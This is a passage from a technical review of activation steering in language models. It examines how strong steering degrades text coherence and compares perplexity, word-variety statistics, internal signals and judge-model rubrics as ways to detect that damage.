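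Jeong's program always picked the most probable token, so at the theoretical limit it would repeat a single token. Llama and Qwen, in the incoherent group, instead produced text with very high perplexity. They had probably not reached the limit, so the preceding words still affected what came next, though no longer in a sensible way.

An independent emotion classifier detected the intended emotional shift in 37 of 40 comparisons across the study, but it did not assess coherence.

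### Failure in the late layers

Srivastav's experiments show where in the network strong steering does the most harm. They cover seven models of roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters and about 1.3 million generated texts of up to 40 tokens each. At each layer, Srivastav looked for the direction that best separated sentences in two languages, then pushed the activations along it by a multiple of the average distance between the languages.

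Twenty profiles cover the full depth of a network, each for one model and one direction of change, such as English to Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B. All 20 show breakdown in the late layers when steering was strong enough. Breakdown began at a median of about 0.75 of the network's depth, or around layer 24 in a 32-layer model. The final layer was clearly worse than the rest in only 12 profiles, so the weak area is usually a whole region of late layers.

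Repetition rose sharply in these layers, and token entropy, which falls as the choice of tokens narrows, dropped in 19 of the 20 profiles. This fits the prediction that strong steering concentrates probability on a few tokens. But severe repetition did not always come with a sharp fall in entropy. In Qwen3.5-2B, strong late steering from Chinese to English caused both, while steering from English to Chinese could make the text highly repetitive without the same fall.

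One likely reason for the late failures is that a vector added near the end has few layers left to absorb it, so it acts almost directly on the token scores. The size of the change may also contribute. Srivastav notes that the same α produces changes of different sizes at different layers, so the effects of depth and size are hard to separate.

Steering cannot always avoid the late layers. In Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23, and most of that range lies beyond the median point of failure. A language detector would not detect the breakdown, because text that repeats one Chinese phrase is still entirely Chinese.

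### Warning signs inside the model

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) tested whether signals inside the model could reveal failed steering without a judge. They steered the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models towards nine concepts, such as anger, London and weddings. The models continued the words "I think" for 30 tokens.

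The branching factor measures how many choices the model effectively has for the next token. It is the exponential of the entropy H:

B = exp(H), where H = −Σ p(z)·log p(z)

If four tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, B is 4. In the joy example from the previous section, B is 2.5 without steering, 2.7 at α = 1 and 1.5 at α = 3. Jafari and colleagues average B over the generated tokens.

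Another signal is based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z)·log(p(z)/q(z))

It is zero when the two are identical. Here q is the steering vector's own vocabulary. To find it, the researchers feed the vector into the part of the model that turns activations into token probabilities. They do the same with the activation before steering (p) and after it (p̂), and calculate

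KL(p ‖ q) − KL(p̂ ‖ q)

A positive result means that steering moved the activation towards the words the vector favours.

Steering also lowered the maximum attention weight in the layer immediately after the intervention. Each attention head distributes weights that add up to one over the tokens so far, and a high maximum means that the head is concentrating on one of them. In that layer, the maximum correlated with the coherence scores of two judge models, GPT-4o-mini (0.71) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.72), while later layers showed no comparable correlation. The judges' instructions defined coherence as "coherent and grammatically correct", so the correlation may partly reflect grammar.

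The researchers then trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the judges' scores from the steering strength, the branching factor and the KL measures. On steering set-ups not seen in training, it explained about 47% of the variance (R²) in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 54% in Gemini's. Each score was the product of concept and coherence, so a coherent text that ignored the concept would still score low. The result therefore doesn't show how well the signals predict coherence alone. It is also unclear how much the internal signals added, because steering strength was one of the inputs.

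Rising entropy is ambiguous even as a sign of success. Four equally likely words give a branching factor of 4 whether they are all about London or have nothing in common. Jafari and colleagues illustrate this with two hand-picked runs on the concept of Christianity, which had nearly identical branching factors but scored 0.22 and 0.11. The better run used a method that rotates the activation towards the vector without changing its length, and its KL measure showed a clear shift towards the vector's vocabulary. The worse run added the vector in the usual way, at a higher strength, and showed no such shift, so they interpret its extra entropy as uninformative flattening.

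The KL measure also has a weakness. A shift towards the vector's vocabulary can show that the vector is having its intended effect, but not that the text is still coherent. According to the theory, the vector alone determines the output at very high strengths, so the activation should lie very close to that vocabulary even though the text has collapsed.

Fan and colleagues found that failure can be detected from the first few tokens of an answer. They labelled 1.4 million steered answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered (no longer addressing the prompt coherently). They then compared the activations with and without the vector over each answer's first few tokens, and used these comparisons and the steering strength as inputs to another tree-based model. The model identified 87–93% of over-steered answers. With ordinary difference-of-means vectors, the first two tokens supplied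 over 75% of the information it used. But it misclassified 20–37% of successful answers as under-steered, so it is better at predicting collapse than at finding the right strength. The over-steered category also combines loops, lost prompts and all other incoherent answers.

### Telling steering damage from ordinary failure

Language models also loop without steering, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and which Jeong, Klerings and colleagues, and Srivastav all used in their experiments. Comparing steered text with an unsteered baseline doesn't show whether the damage comes from the vector's particular direction, the steering strength or the requested trait, so further controls are needed.

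Macocco and colleagues tested the effect of the concept alone by prompting models for the same 60 concepts they had steered towards, with the same sampling settings. In models without instruction tuning, prompted text was more fluent than steered text and more clearly about the concept. Writing about a concept such as carrots therefore doesn't in itself make text loop.

Srivastav made a similar comparison with 200 multiple-choice science questions in English, using Qwen3.5-2B and either prompting or steering it to reason in Chinese.

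| Share of questions | Unsteered | Prompt asks for Chinese | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 92.0% | 85.5% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| Valid final answer given | 100.0% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| Reasoning in Chinese | 0.0% | 70.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% |

Moderate steering left 26 questions without a valid final answer, compared with 2 for prompting. Of the valid answers under moderate steering, 92.5% were correct, so most of the loss in accuracy came from missing or invalid final answers. The comparison slightly favours prompting because it produced Chinese in fewer answers. The accuracy gap between the two methods could also be due to chance (p = 0.132).

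Srivastav also steered with random vectors of equal length to test whether any push of that size would have the same effect. When steering Qwen3.5-2B from English to Chinese at layer 18, the language vector produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random vector produced 2.7%. When steering from Chinese to English, the language vector reduced the share of Chinese from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector reduced it only to 86.6%. The language switch therefore depends on the direction of the vector. However, some larger Qwen models also drifted towards English under random vectors, so an unexpected change of language does not prove that the steering vector contains that language.

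Srivastav scored this control on language, not coherence, so the result doesn't show whether random vectors cause loops as readily as chosen ones. In theory, a large enough random vector should also make the prompt irrelevant, because the limit in the previous section holds for any vector. Either kind of vector could then cause loops, but a loop on the word "carrot" would be specific to a concept vector. A useful experiment would lengthen both vectors step by step and record the vector length at which each one breaks the text.

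Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used random vectors to find layers where small disturbances have large effects on the output. On Gemma-2-2B, steering tended to work worse in the more sensitive layers (a correlation of −0.71 across five kinds of task). The disturbances were only 1% of the activation's length and the tasks called for a single token, so these results can't show how a longer text breaks down.

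Raising the sampling temperature of an unsteered model tests whether extra randomness alone would cause the disorder. Each token's score is divided by the temperature T before the softmax, so values above 1 make the probabilities more even. In the joy example, the unsteered model at T = 1.4 has the same branching factor as the model steered at α = 1, about 2.7, but the probability of "tired" is 0.53 in the unsteered model and only 0.12 in the steered one.

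To run this control on real text, a researcher would raise the unsteered model's temperature until its average branching factor matched the steered model's, then compare the coherence of the two models' answers. If they were equally incoherent, randomness would be enough to explain the incoherence. If the steered answers were worse, the vector would be doing damage beyond adding randomness. The control suits incoherent text like that of Jeong's Llama models. It doesn't suit repetitive collapse, because the choice of tokens usually narrows there, and a higher temperature would widen it.

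## Perplexity, word variety and other text statistics

Srivastav's study alone produced about 1.3 million texts, far more than anyone could read. Steering researchers therefore often rely on statistics that a program can calculate from the text with little computation. Perplexity, the most common, detects jumbled text well, but repetitive text also scores well on it. Counts of different words roughly reverse this, detecting repetition but missing jumbled text.

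### Perplexity depends on the model that measures it

To calculate perplexity, a researcher feeds a finished text into a language model and records the probability that the model gives to each token in turn. For a text of T tokens, y₁ to y_T,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | all tokens before y_t))

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. It is also 4 if half the tokens have a probability of 1/2 and the other half 1/8, because the formula averages logarithms. Perplexity looks similar to the branching factor in the previous section, but it measures how unlikely the steered model's text is under the scoring model rather than the choices available to the steered model.

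Macocco and colleagues score all their texts with a separate model, OLMo2-13B, because they don't know in advance how each method distorts a model's own probabilities. Izawa and colleagues instead score the text with the same model that wrote it, with steering switched off. This measures how far the text departs from what the model would normally write, but some of that departure is intended. For example, if a model is steered to talk like a pirate, its text will have high perplexity under the unsteered model even if it is well written.

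Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, partly avoid this problem. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a malicious system prompt and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They then scored the answers with the unsteered model, which they instructed in its system prompt to show the good behaviour, so that an honest answer would not count as surprising. With most of their methods, average surprise was lowest near the steering strength that also got the best scores from a judge model. Low average surprise could mean that the answer was well written, that it showed the intended trait, or both.

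They scored only the first 50 tokens of each answer, to keep answers of different lengths comparable. A loop that started later would therefore not affect the score. At high strengths, ordinary steering towards compassion lengthened the answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, so the score covered only about a twentieth of the text.

A third kind of perplexity measures how well the steered model predicts existing text, rather than text it generated. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 4.81 without steering and stayed near that with random vectors, but it reached 276 with one of the vectors for suppressing fabrication, which means the model had become bad at predicting ordinary writing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the same thing, as cross-entropy, in their tests of the theory.

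Because of these differences, perplexities from separate studies are not comparable. For example, unsteered text has a mean perplexity of 2.27 in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) and 13.98 in *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

### Why repetitive text has low perplexity

*Learning to Break the Loop* repeated a sentence up to 100 times and measured the probability of its words in each copy. The probability rose almost steadily with the number of copies and then levelled off. The same happened with a string of randomly drawn words, so even repeated nonsense becomes predictable. Scoring the text with a separate model does not avoid this problem, because that model has the same tendency.

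Repeating a sentence can improve a text's perplexity with every copy, even as the text gets worse. Suppose the tokens in SmolLM3-3B's sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" have an average log-probability of −3 the first time and −0.1 in every later copy. One copy then has a perplexity of e³, or about 20. Ten copies have an average negative log-probability of (3 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.39, which gives a perplexity of about 1.5.

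Researchers knew about this problem before activation steering became common. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue web pages for up to 200 tokens, using several methods of picking the next token. They then scored the continuations with GPT-2.

| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages that fell into repetition |
|---|---|---|
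| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always the most probable token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Sampling from all tokens rarely caused loops but often produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, not the lowest possible. For steered text, therefore, a large fall in perplexity from the unsteered baseline is as much a warning as a large rise.

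Averaging perplexity over many texts can hide both looping and jumbled text. If half the answers loop at a perplexity of 4 and the other half are jumbled at 20, the mean is 12, close to the value for human writers in the table. Zheng and colleagues, who steer Llama models towards values such as justice and tradition, report a mean of 16.05 with steering and 13.98 without, and describe this as minimal degradation. Yet their default steering method has a repetition rate of 17.3%. They give no repetition rate for unsteered text, so it is unclear how much of the repetition comes from steering, but the small change in perplexity does not rule out steering as a cause.

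Izawa and colleagues found no clear correlation between perplexity and a judge model's coherence scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether they amplified or suppressed a persona, although coherence collapsed at much lower steering strengths when they amplified it. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity followed the loss of coherence more closely. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was even less informative. It fell by no more than 0.5% for all personas except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent.

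### Counting words and comparing texts

The type-token ratio is the number of different words (types) in a text divided by the number of all its words (tokens, which in this case means whole words):

TTR = V / N

*Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (Labbé, Labbé and Savoy, 2026) illustrates the count with "I saw a man with a saw". The sentence has seven words but five different ones, so its ratio of different words to total words is 0.71. The count ignores meaning, so it treats the verb "saw" and the tool as one word.

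The carrot sentence has ten words, of which six are different: "if", "you", "are", "a", "carrot" and "then". Its type-token ratio is 0.6. Written twice, it has twenty words but still six different ones, so the ratio drops to 0.3. With ten copies it is 0.06. Repetition lowers both perplexity and the type-token ratio, but only a low ratio counts as a bad sign.

Ordinary prose also repeats words like "the", so some researchers count repeated sequences instead. An n-gram is a run of n neighbouring words or tokens. One common measure is the share of n-grams that have already occurred in the text:

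repetition = 1 − (different n-grams / all n-grams)

The carrot sentence contains seven four-word sequences, and "you are a carrot" occurs twice, so the repetition is 1/7, or 0.14. If the sentence is written twice in a row, it contains 17 sequences, of which nine are different, and the repetition rises to 8/17, or 0.47. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) applies Distinct-2, a similar measure for word pairs, to steered summaries. When Herbster and colleagues steered towards compassion with a fixed vector, the share of repeated 4-grams within a reply rose from about 0.04 to 0.18 over a ten-turn conversation. With honesty steering, it stayed below 0.05.

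Other statistics compare whole texts. A sentence encoder is a network that turns texts into vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. Macocco and colleagues define generation similarity as the average cosine over all pairs of texts that a model wrote under one method for one concept. A high value means the model keeps writing similar texts, even if there is no repetition within any one of them.

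They also check whether steering changes the grammar of the text. A program labels each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and the KL divergence described in the previous section measures how far the frequencies of these labels differ from those in unsteered text. If steering raises the share of nouns from a quarter of the words to half, and all other words count as one class, the divergence is 0.13.

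### A test of the statistics against judged fluency

Macocco and colleagues compared these statistics with a judge model's scores. They used Qwen3 at 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3-3B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (further trained to follow requests). They tried to make the models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots, skating or mathematics, in response to 100 prompts that mention none of them, such as "Describe a place" or "Tell a story".

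Three of the five methods were activation steering. CAA adds a difference-of-means vector. ITI trains a classifier to distinguish between activations for texts with and without the concept, then shifts activations in the direction the classifier finds. Linear AcT learns a transformation that makes activations for texts without the concept resemble those for texts with it. The other two methods were prompting the model to specialise in the concept and fine-tuning it on 400 sentences about the concept. Each combination of model, method and concept produced 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens.

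OLMo2-32B judged each text, giving it 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, presence of the concept and following the prompt. The researchers checked these scores against their own ratings. In base models, steering that brought out the concept made the text much less fluent, largely because of repetition. Of the three steering methods, CAA offered the best compromise between fluency and presence of the concept. Fine-tuning and prompting both did better than steering on these two measures, but steering was better at the separate task of keeping toxic language out of the text.

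The instruction-tuned models kept almost perfect fluency under steering, mainly because steering barely affected them. They wrote about the concept hardly more often than without it, so their high fluency scores don't show that steering is harmless to such models. Izawa and colleagues did steer instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B until their text collapsed.

Macocco and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the statistics with the judge. This correlation is 1 if two measures put all items in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and 0 if neither measure tends to rise or fall with the other. The correlation with fluency was 0 for perplexity and 0.81 for the type-token ratio. Five of their texts show why the two statistics differ so much. The perplexities are theirs, and the word counts are based on the texts they print, ignoring capital letters.

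| Text | Perplexity | Different words / all words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 3 / 18 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 14 / 24 | 0.58 |
| A statement about London and its population | 14.41 | 15 / 15 | 1.00 |
| The opening of a tale about a rabbit | 17.47 | 19 / 21 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 6 / 7 | 0.86 |

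The loop has the lowest perplexity, and a well-formed question has the highest. The question is short, so the scoring model has little context for predicting its words, and "carrot" is unexpected after "the sound of the". Text from fine-tuned models also had high perplexity because it was ornate, for example comparing the rustle of fabric to a whisper.

A rank correlation of 0 shows that lower perplexity is not generally better. Perplexity could still be useful, because the correlation would also be near 0 if the most fluent texts had middling perplexity and texts at both extremes were bad. Holtzman and colleagues would expect this pattern, and the published correlations don't test for it.

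Macocco and colleagues calculated the figure of 0.81 from 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, including no intervention. It shows that the ratio ranks methods in nearly the same order as the judge, but not that it can pick out the broken texts within one method. The judge's instructions also list repetition as a reason for the lowest fluency score, so part of the agreement comes from the judge penalizing the same repetition that lowers the type-token ratio. The judge is also instructed to disregard coherence with any wider context, so a good correlation with its scores is little evidence that the ratio measures whether the sentences of a text belong together.

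Sentence-encoder comparisons worked well for other purposes. The similarity between a text and the name of its concept correlated at 0.97 with the judge's concept score, but repetition inflates it. This similarity was 0.60 for the carrot loop and 0.54 for the sensible sentences about vitamin A. The similarity between a text and its prompt correlated at 0.83 with the score for following the prompt. This similarity was only 0.04 for the skating text that answered "Narrate a conflict". It can also mislead, since "I don't have secrets to share" is close in meaning to the prompt "Tell a secret" but refuses it.

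### The effect of length

Longer texts have lower type-token ratios even when nothing is wrong with them, because a writer runs out of new words faster than of things to say. Linguists describe this with Heaps' law, V = K·N^β, where K and β are constants and β is less than 1. Dividing by N gives

TTR = K · N^(β−1)

*Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez, 2024) reports β between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of English, Spanish and Turkish text, which means that doubling the length of a text lowers its type-token ratio by 24–28%. Each collection contained over a billion words, so the exact percentages may not hold for a 100-word answer, but the ratio still tends to fall as the answer gets longer.

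Differences in length can considerably distort comparisons between texts. In the first US presidential debate of 2024, Trump's ratio of different words to total words was 0.147 over 8,064 words, and Biden's was 0.177 over 6,729. Labbé and colleagues estimate that Trump would have used 1,062 different words in a speech as long as Biden's, a ratio of 0.158. By this estimate, length accounts for more than a third of the gap.

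Steering often changes the length of a text, which affects its type-token ratio. Compassion steering that lengthens an answer from 360 to 1,000 tokens will lower the ratio even if the extra text is good, while a steered model's refusal of a few short sentences will have a higher ratio than the full unsteered answer. Macocco and colleagues limited their texts to 100 tokens and found that the comparisons hardly changed with a limit of 300, but texts under the limit still differed in length. Their instruction-tuned models typically wrote shorter texts with more varied vocabulary and were also the most fluent, so length may account for some of the correlation of 0.81.

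One remedy is to calculate the ratio in a fixed-size window, move the window through the text one word at a time, and average the results. This moving-average ratio makes long and short texts more comparable, but the window has to be longer than the repeated loops to detect them. If the model repeats a 100-word paragraph, for example, a 50-word window never contains two copies of the same sentence.

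### Shuffled sentences

None of the word counts change when the sentences of a coherent answer are put in the wrong order. For example, here is a constructed answer to the question about the bicycle chain: "Wipe the chain dry after each ride. Then put a drop of oil on every link. Finally, wipe off the oil that is left on the outside." It has 22 different words among 27, a type-token ratio of 0.81. If the last sentence moves to the front, the answer begins with "Finally" and the reader has to wipe off oil before applying any. The type-token ratio is still 0.81, and the divergence between the two versions' parts of speech is zero, because both versions contain the same words.

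Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues point out that the type-token ratio ignores how often each word occurs, and discuss word entropy as a measure that takes this into account. But entropy, like the type-token ratio, stays the same when words are reordered, because it depends only on their frequencies. Counts of n-grams do reflect order, but only over a few words. Moving whole sentences changes only the four-word sequences that cross from one sentence into the next, at most three at each boundary.

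The type-token ratio can even be higher for incoherent text. Coherent sentences usually refer to the same things repeatedly, which lowers the ratio, while unrelated sentences have few words in common. The disconnected bicycle text in the first section has a ratio of 0.91, higher than that of the coherent answer about oiling the chain. Ten words picked at random from a dictionary would probably have a ratio of 1. The ratio would therefore miss much of the incoherence in the steered Llama models that Jeong studied, which perplexity detected easily.

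Steering rarely just shuffles sentences. If it disturbs the order of a text and also makes it repetitive, word variety will fall along with coherence, and the two will correlate in that experiment. The correlation would disappear with a method that damages order without causing repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the type-token ratio will be sensitive enough for future methods whose damage is subtler than repeating the concept. They also suggest training such methods to maximise the ratio, but this would probably make it a worse measure, since a method could learn to avoid repeated words and still produce sentences that don't belong together.

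Perplexity does depend on sentence order, since the scoring model reads each sentence after the ones before it. "Finally" is an unlikely first word for an answer, so the shuffled version should have a somewhat higher perplexity. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so one wrong word may change it little. Suppose a 200-token answer contradicts itself by saying "never", which has a probability of 1/1000, instead of "always", which has a probability of 1/2. If all other probabilities stay the same, the average surprise increases by log(500)/200, or about 0.03, and perplexity increases by about 3%. Zheng and colleagues describe a larger increase of 15%, from 13.98 to 16.05, as minimal.

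Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for copying strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type copies one string with complete confidence at any length, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its perplexity on them approaches the lowest possible value as they get longer. One test case is a long row of zeros followed by a single one. The proof relies mainly on the fact that perplexity is an average, so one serious error counts for less as the text grows. Looking at the surprise of each token separately would avoid this. In a shuffled answer, it might reveal a jump at the start of a misplaced sentence, but not whether the cause was a broken connection or an unexpected but sensible change of subject.

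## Overall coherence scores from judge models

Steering researchers also have judge models grade each answer, because word counts can't detect sentences in the wrong order. The judge usually gives a single holistic score for the coherence of the whole text. Researchers have used these scores to find damage that standard benchmarks missed, but studies define coherence so differently that the same text can receive conflicting scores.

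### How a judge model produces a score

A judge's prompt contains an instruction, a rubric that defines the points on the scale, and the text to grade. Some prompts also include the question that the text answers. Researchers usually grade the steered trait in a separate call, so that an answer that strongly expresses the trait doesn't earn extra points for coherence. Bas and Novak, for example, call GPT-4.1 three times per answer, once each for the trait, coherence and relevance.

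Some judges write a short explanation and then a rating. Bas and Novak's judge produces a single token, and they look at the probabilities of its 20 most likely tokens instead of only the one it picks. The usual way to turn such probabilities into a score is a weighted average,

score = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

where k runs over the numbers on the scale. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to "80", 0.3 to "70", 0.1 to "20" and the remaining 0.1 to tokens that aren't numbers. The score is then (40 + 21 + 2)/0.9 = 70. It is lower than the most likely reply of 80 because it takes the judge's uncertainty into account.

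Bas and Novak treat a score as missing if the judge refuses or assigns a total probability below 0.25 to numbers. This could bias the average if broken texts are the ones that get no score. If 80 answers each score 70 and 20 unreadable ones get no score, the mean is 70, but it would be 56 if the unreadable ones counted as zero.

### Different rubrics under similar names

The best-known rubric, from the Persona Vectors pipeline, runs from 0 to 100. *Persona Vectors in Games* prints a version in which the judge receives both the question and the answer, and the prompt describes what scores of 50 and 100 mean. Izawa and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and summarise their version as clarity, absence of hallucinations and lack of confusion, so successfully steering a model towards hallucinating may itself lower the score.

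Herbster and colleagues also score coherence out of 100, but they define it as linguistic quality. Their main text lists fluency, structure and grammaticality. The appendix adds relevance, and its lowest scoring band, from 1 to 24, covers text that is incoherent, nonsensical or off-topic. The appendix mentions the user's question as an input for the compassion judge but not for the coherence judge, so it is unclear how many points an off-topic answer would lose.

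A third family of rubrics follows AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses AxBench's prompts in an evaluation suite called SteerScope. Much like the judge that Macocco and colleagues used, GPT-4o-mini scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of fluency, presence of the concept and relevance to the instruction. The fluency judge receives only the text and is instructed to ignore relevance and "coherence with any broader context".

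*Mind the Performance Gap* adapts a rubric for grading the writing of language learners. Scores run from 1 to 5, and a top score requires a clear purpose, a clear sequence of linked ideas and a structure that suits the task. Of these rubrics, this one is closest to the definition of coherence in the first section.

| Score | Scale | What it covers | Relevance to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coherency" (Izawa and colleagues) | 0–100 | Clarity, no hallucinations, no confusion | Not listed |
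| "Coherence" (Bas and Novak) | 0–100 | Logical consistency and fluency | Separate score |
| "Coherence" (Herbster and colleagues) | 0–100 | Fluency, structure, grammar | Listed only in the appendix |
| "Coherence" (*Mind the Performance Gap*) | 1–5 | Purpose, linked ideas, organisation | Part of the score |
| "Fluency" (Yang and colleagues) | 0–2 | Grammar, natural phrasing, no repetition | Separate score |

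A coherence score can depend heavily on whether the judge model sees the question along with the text. For the bicycle texts in the first section, even a very capable judge can't be expected to give the text about bread dough a lower score if its input leaves out the question about the bicycle chain.

The self-contradictory text, which forbids oiling the chain and then recommends it, is harder to catch with the AxBench prompts. Its sentences are fluent and it stays on the topic of the question, so it could get 2 points on all three scales if the target concept were "oil". The concept judge is instructed to ignore logical coherence, the relevance judge to ignore coherence, and the fluency judge to ignore coherence with the wider context. None of the three scores should reflect the contradiction, although a judge may not follow its instructions strictly.

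### Collapse that benchmarks missed

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically helpless character. For each persona, they combined 20 questions with ten system prompts, five that called for the trait and five that suppressed it, which gave 200 answers for the judge to score. They averaged the results over five runs.

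MMLU accuracy barely changed for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths where coherence had collapsed. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell somewhat, but only at strengths above the point where coherence began to break down. A researcher who relied on these two tests would have missed severe damage in some models.

One likely reason is that a multiple-choice test requires very little text. Yang and colleagues, for example, read MMLU answers from the probabilities of the answer options, so the model writes nothing that could turn into a loop. *Mind the Performance Gap* instead had models reason in writing before they chose an answer, and accuracy fell along with coherence.

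That study tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", the tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, and changes their values during generation. The researchers combined 14 such requests with 171 MMLU questions under four conditions, which gave 9,576 answers per model. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence on scales up to 5.

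| | No request | Prompting | Auto Steer | Prompting and Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 8B: correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 70B: correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

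The damage varied greatly between behaviours. When Auto Steer made the 8B model humorous, mean coherence was 1.4 and accuracy was 32.2%. When it made the model concise, accuracy was still 60.8%. Academic questions already call for concise or diplomatic answers, so Auto Steer may have had less to change for those behaviours.

Prompting for the same 14 behaviours did not reduce coherence, which suggests that the behaviours themselves did not cause the damage. However, prompting changed behaviour less than Auto Steer did, so the comparison slightly favours prompting. The study tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a weaker setting might have kept most of the change in behaviour with less damage.

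Bas and Novak varied the strength from 1 to 20. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout and came close to zero at large strengths. Their mean coherence of 49.3, against about 88 for prompting, seems to cover all these strengths (see the first section). Such a mean depends heavily on the range of strengths tested. If coherence were 85 at strengths 1 to 5 and 10 at every higher strength, the same steering method would have a mean of 29 for strengths up to 20 but 48 for strengths up to 10.

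### Choosing an operating point

To avoid this problem, researchers often compare methods at an operating point, a combination of layer, steering strength and steered tokens. Herbster and colleagues choose the point with the highest trait score among those that keep at least 90% of baseline coherence. The baseline is the unsteered model with a system prompt that asks for the good behaviour.

In 112 scenarios, a malicious system prompt instructed Llama-3.3-70B to conceal a mistake it had made, and steering had to restore honesty. In another 40, the prompt instructed the model to be dismissive towards people in distress, and steering had to restore compassion. A classifier trained on activations from good and bad answers provided the steering direction and a boundary m between the two.

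The researchers compared three methods. The first adds the same multiple of the steering vector to every token. The other two first measure how far along the steering direction a token's activation lies (its projection, ρ) and change it only if ρ is below m. One of them moves the activation to a fixed target on the good side. The other reflects it across the boundary:

ρ → ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 2 and α = 1, the reflection moves an activation of −1 to 5 and one of 1.5 to 2.5, and leaves one of 3 unchanged. So it makes large changes only to activations far on the wrong side of m, whereas a target of 6 would move both −1 and 1.5 to 6.

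The table gives the results at the chosen operating points, with steering on all tokens, including those of the prompt.

| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
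| Malicious prompt, reflection | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

The 90% rule sets the minimum coherence at 85.5 for honesty and 84.6 for compassion, so all three methods pass. The dismissive answers scored only 88 for coherence without any steering, so the judge's coherence scores apparently depended partly on tone. The fixed vector is better compared with the good system prompt, which produced about as much compassion (81 against 78). The vector's coherence score was 7 points lower than the prompt's.

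A model could pass the rule and still be damaged. At the same operating points, the fixed vector lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of general assistance, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Izawa and colleagues found the opposite, with coherence collapsing while MMLU scores barely changed. Researchers therefore need both coherence scores and capability tests. The rule also applies only to single answers, so it can miss damage that builds up over a longer conversation.

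Other studies use different standards. Izawa and colleagues consider text coherent enough if it scores at least 80, and Jin and colleagues use 75. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes mean scores of around 60–70 as "relatively high". *Persona Vectors in Games* instead limits the steering strength, mostly to between −3 and 3, because at larger values the model's stated reasons sometimes didn't match its choices and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

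*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used an AxBench-like judge on models that generate both text and images. At the strength where the concept appeared most often in text, fluency was about three quarters of its unsteered level. A researcher who maximises the concept alone would choose this strength, even though it would fail a requirement to keep 90% of unsteered fluency.

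The rubric can matter even more than how high the limit is set. The next table gives invented scores for one steering vector, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Strength | Trait | Linguistic quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| 1 | 40 | 94 | 90 |
| 2 | 65 | 92 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | 85 | 60 | 15 |

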